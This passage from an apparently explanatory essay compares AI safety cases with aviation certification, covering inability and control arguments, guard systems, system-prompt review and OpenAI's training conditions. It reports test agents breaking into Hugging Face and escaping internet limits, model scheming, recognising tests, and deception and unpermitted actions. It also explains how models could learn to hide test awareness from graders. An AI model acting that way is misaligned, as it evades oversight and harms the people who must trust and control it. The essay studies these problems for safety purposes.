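      - **Evidence:** Specialists compared the tasks with past attacks on such systems.
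    - **Sub-claim:** The model cannot do the tasks.
      - **Evidence:** It failed in all 300 attempts.
    - **Sub-claim:** The failures reflect its real ability.
      - **Evidence:** Testers removed its tendency to refuse, gave it better tools and trained it on solved examples, and it still failed.
    - **Sub-claim:** Users cannot make it more capable than the version in the tests.
      - **Evidence:** The website does not let them retrain the model or connect tools to it.

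Setting out the case this way makes it easier to criticize. A critic could object to the argument itself, because a model that cannot carry out an attack might still explain enough for a person to do so. The company would then have to add trials in which untrained people attempt the tasks with and without the model's help. Another critic might point out that 300 failures in a row don't rule out success by a more persistent attacker. If the model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 22% chance of failing 300 times in a row, but an attacker who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed.

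This is an inability argument, the simplest kind of safety case for an AI model. If the model cannot cause the harm under any circumstances, the company does not need to show that it has good intentions or that its safeguards work. METR made the same kind of argument about GPT-5.6 Sol and automated research.

Once a model has improved enough to do dangerous tasks, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. The developer has to argue instead that safeguards would stop an attack, or that the model would not take part in one. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have sketched an argument of the first kind, called a control safety case. The second kind is harder to support because the evidence has to come from situations in which the model might detect that it is being tested.

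### What advocates and safety engineers want

Supporters of safety cases want AI developers to bear the burden of proof, as aircraft makers do in certification. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies building the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

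The strongest reason for this approach is that nobody has a tested list of objectives for such models, so a regulator cannot require developers to complete one. It can still ask for an argument and look for the weak step. But the proposal leaves out companies that build products on someone else's model, such as the airline in the earlier example. The airline, not the model's developer, knows the intended function. The developer could make a good case about break-ins without having considered maintenance logs.

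Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, support safety cases for AI but think current ones have lost much of what makes the method useful. One published case attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument for why the evidence is enough, so a reviewer has no reasoning to check.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that developers start most AI safety cases after the model is finished and base them on testers having found nothing wrong. They argue that airplanes are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a lack of crashes during testing would not be enough to show that an airplane is safe. They want developers to keep a log of hazards from the start, remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk. For weapons-related knowledge,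 this could mean changing the training data first, then training the model to refuse, then adding a separate safeguard.

A company that waits until a model is finished loses easy opportunities to prevent harm, but acting earlier does not avoid the problem of measurement. An engineer who thickens an engine part can calculate how much stronger it will be, but a developer who removes dangerous biology papers from the training data still has to test the model to find out whether it learned the same material from other sources.

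Feakins and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research and OpenAI as an example of how training might reduce the rate of scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But Apollo Research and OpenAI could not rule out that some of the reduction came from models recognising that they were being tested, so the developer would not know the size of the risk it was accepting.

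Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth the effort. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence because he thinks writing safety cases makes people reason worse. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons it isn't. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", and their remedy is to gather evidence of risks before anyone writes the conclusion.

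### Trusting the model as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the principle that engineers must thoroughly understand any component on which safety depends. They consider such understanding infeasible for systems based on machine learning, so they recommend that designers rely on a machine-learning component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that guard against its mistakes, as in run-time assurance.

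This works well for the maintenance tool. An ordinary program can search the log for part numbers that appear more than once and alert the planner if the model has left one out. It will miss a defect that two mechanics described in different words, but it will catch many omissions without relying on the model.

A general assistant is much harder to guard. If it gives legal advice, a program would need to know the law to recognise a wrong answer. The developer can use a second model as the guard, but the two may make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards often need machine learning themselves, and suggest ways of limiting how much anyone has to trust them, such as using several different guards. Their approach is most convincing where designers can restrict what the model can do. For example, an assistant that can only suggest bank transfers needs a less reliable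 guard than one that can make them.

### Certifying the instructions

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, accepts that DO-178C cannot apply to an AI model, but proposes applying some of the standard's ideas to a model's written instructions. Companies usually give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before a user types anything. The system prompt is an ordinary document, so a reviewer can check it even if nobody can check the model's weights.

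Zietsman wants such a document to say how someone will verify each instruction, what evidence would be good enough, and when the document expires. He takes the expiry rule from DO-330, the standard for qualifying software tools. A developer who moves a qualified tool to a new environment must show that the two environments are equivalent, or the qualification lapses.

The requirement that the maintenance tool "summarise the log accurately" would fail this review. The airline could instead specify that the tool must list every defect that recurs within 90 days, that a planner will compare ten summaries a week with the full logs, and that the airline will repeat its tests if the supplier changes the model or the fleet gains a new type of aircraft. This would be clearly better and would cost the airline very little.

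Zietsman overestimates what completeness can show, though. He treats requirements as complete under DO-178C when each one traces to evidence and every piece of the program traces back to a requirement. But all these links can be in place while a requirement is missing. Even a perfect system prompt gives no assurance that the model will follow it. Zietsman reports that 37% of AI governance documents fall below a threshold for structural quality. That figure needs independent confirmation, because the preprint also promotes PromptQ, a framework from his own research programme.

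### OpenAI's conditions for continuing to train

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, another agent used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error stage of training that can reward a model for cheating if the cheating raises its score.

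The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main technical measures:

- Developers check the training data and penalise models that exploit faults in a task.
- They track how often the model recognises a test, and set a level at which this blocks further progress.
- Automated graders do not see the model's chain of thought.
- Developers repeatedly attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model works, to find ways out.
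- Monitors watch the model's actions and can pause a run, and the records go into storage that nobody can alter.

The rule that graders cannot see the chain of thought supports the rule about test awareness. If graders could see it, they might mark the model down for writing "this looks like a test". The model could then learn to leave the sentence out, and measured awareness would fall even though the model still recognised the test. METR had already praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought.

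IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese technology news report, says that several senior leaders would review the safety case for a training run and that each could veto the run. Those in charge of the run would be accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. All these people work for the developer, so the vetoes are an internal check.

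OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and says the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" will make it hard for them to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not employees' and customers' use of the finished model.

The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The doubt seems justified. Each of these sensible measures could reveal or prevent a particular kind of failure, but a list of them is closer to DO-178C's objectives than to an argument. Someone would still have to explain why these measures are sufficient for this model. DO-178C's safety record supported its use for years without such a written explanation, but OpenAI's list has no safety record.

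There is some evidence that OpenAI acts on its test results. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases, trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

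Later that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The first requirement would cover monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This is a sensible place to start, because almost all other evidence about a model's behaviour depends on it. OpenAI also says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so the evidence may be weakest for the most capable models, where it matters most.

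### Standards that came from accidents

One objection to all these proposals is that aviation developed its standards over decades, from many accidents and on designs that changed slowly, while general-purpose AI development moves much faster. The limit of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the accident rates of the 1960s, and RTCA revised its software standard only three times between 1982 and 2011. OpenAI, for example, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing the model it was meant to follow.

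The objection is right about the numbers and the objectives. Their authority comes largely from the record of earlier products, which is weak evidence about a very different new one. An AI company can accumulate a billion conversations faster than an airline can accumulate a billion flight hours, but many of those conversations may have been with a model the company has already replaced.

The objection is weaker against the reasoning behind certification. Engineers did not need a history of crashes to learn that a test should be able to expose the fault it is meant to detect, or that an old result may not apply to a changed system. Regulators also had to judge Concorde before they had any experience of supersonic airliners.

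In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that AI companies could learn from nuclear power, where oversight grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms in 1992, four years after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. But Britain's nuclear industry had been writing safety cases since 1965, 14 years before Three Mile Island, so an industry can adopt them before its best-known accidents.

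Waiting for accidents is also a poor plan if the first serious one could be far larger than a plane crash. After an airliner crashes, the authorities can ground the others of its type, but they might have no similar way to stop the use of a model that thousands of people had already copied.

A narrow use could still produce the kind of record that aviation has. If the airline kept one frozen version of its maintenance tool for five years and compared a sample of summaries with the full logs every week, it would learn how often the tool left out a defect. It would need a supplier willing to keep the same model available for all five years.
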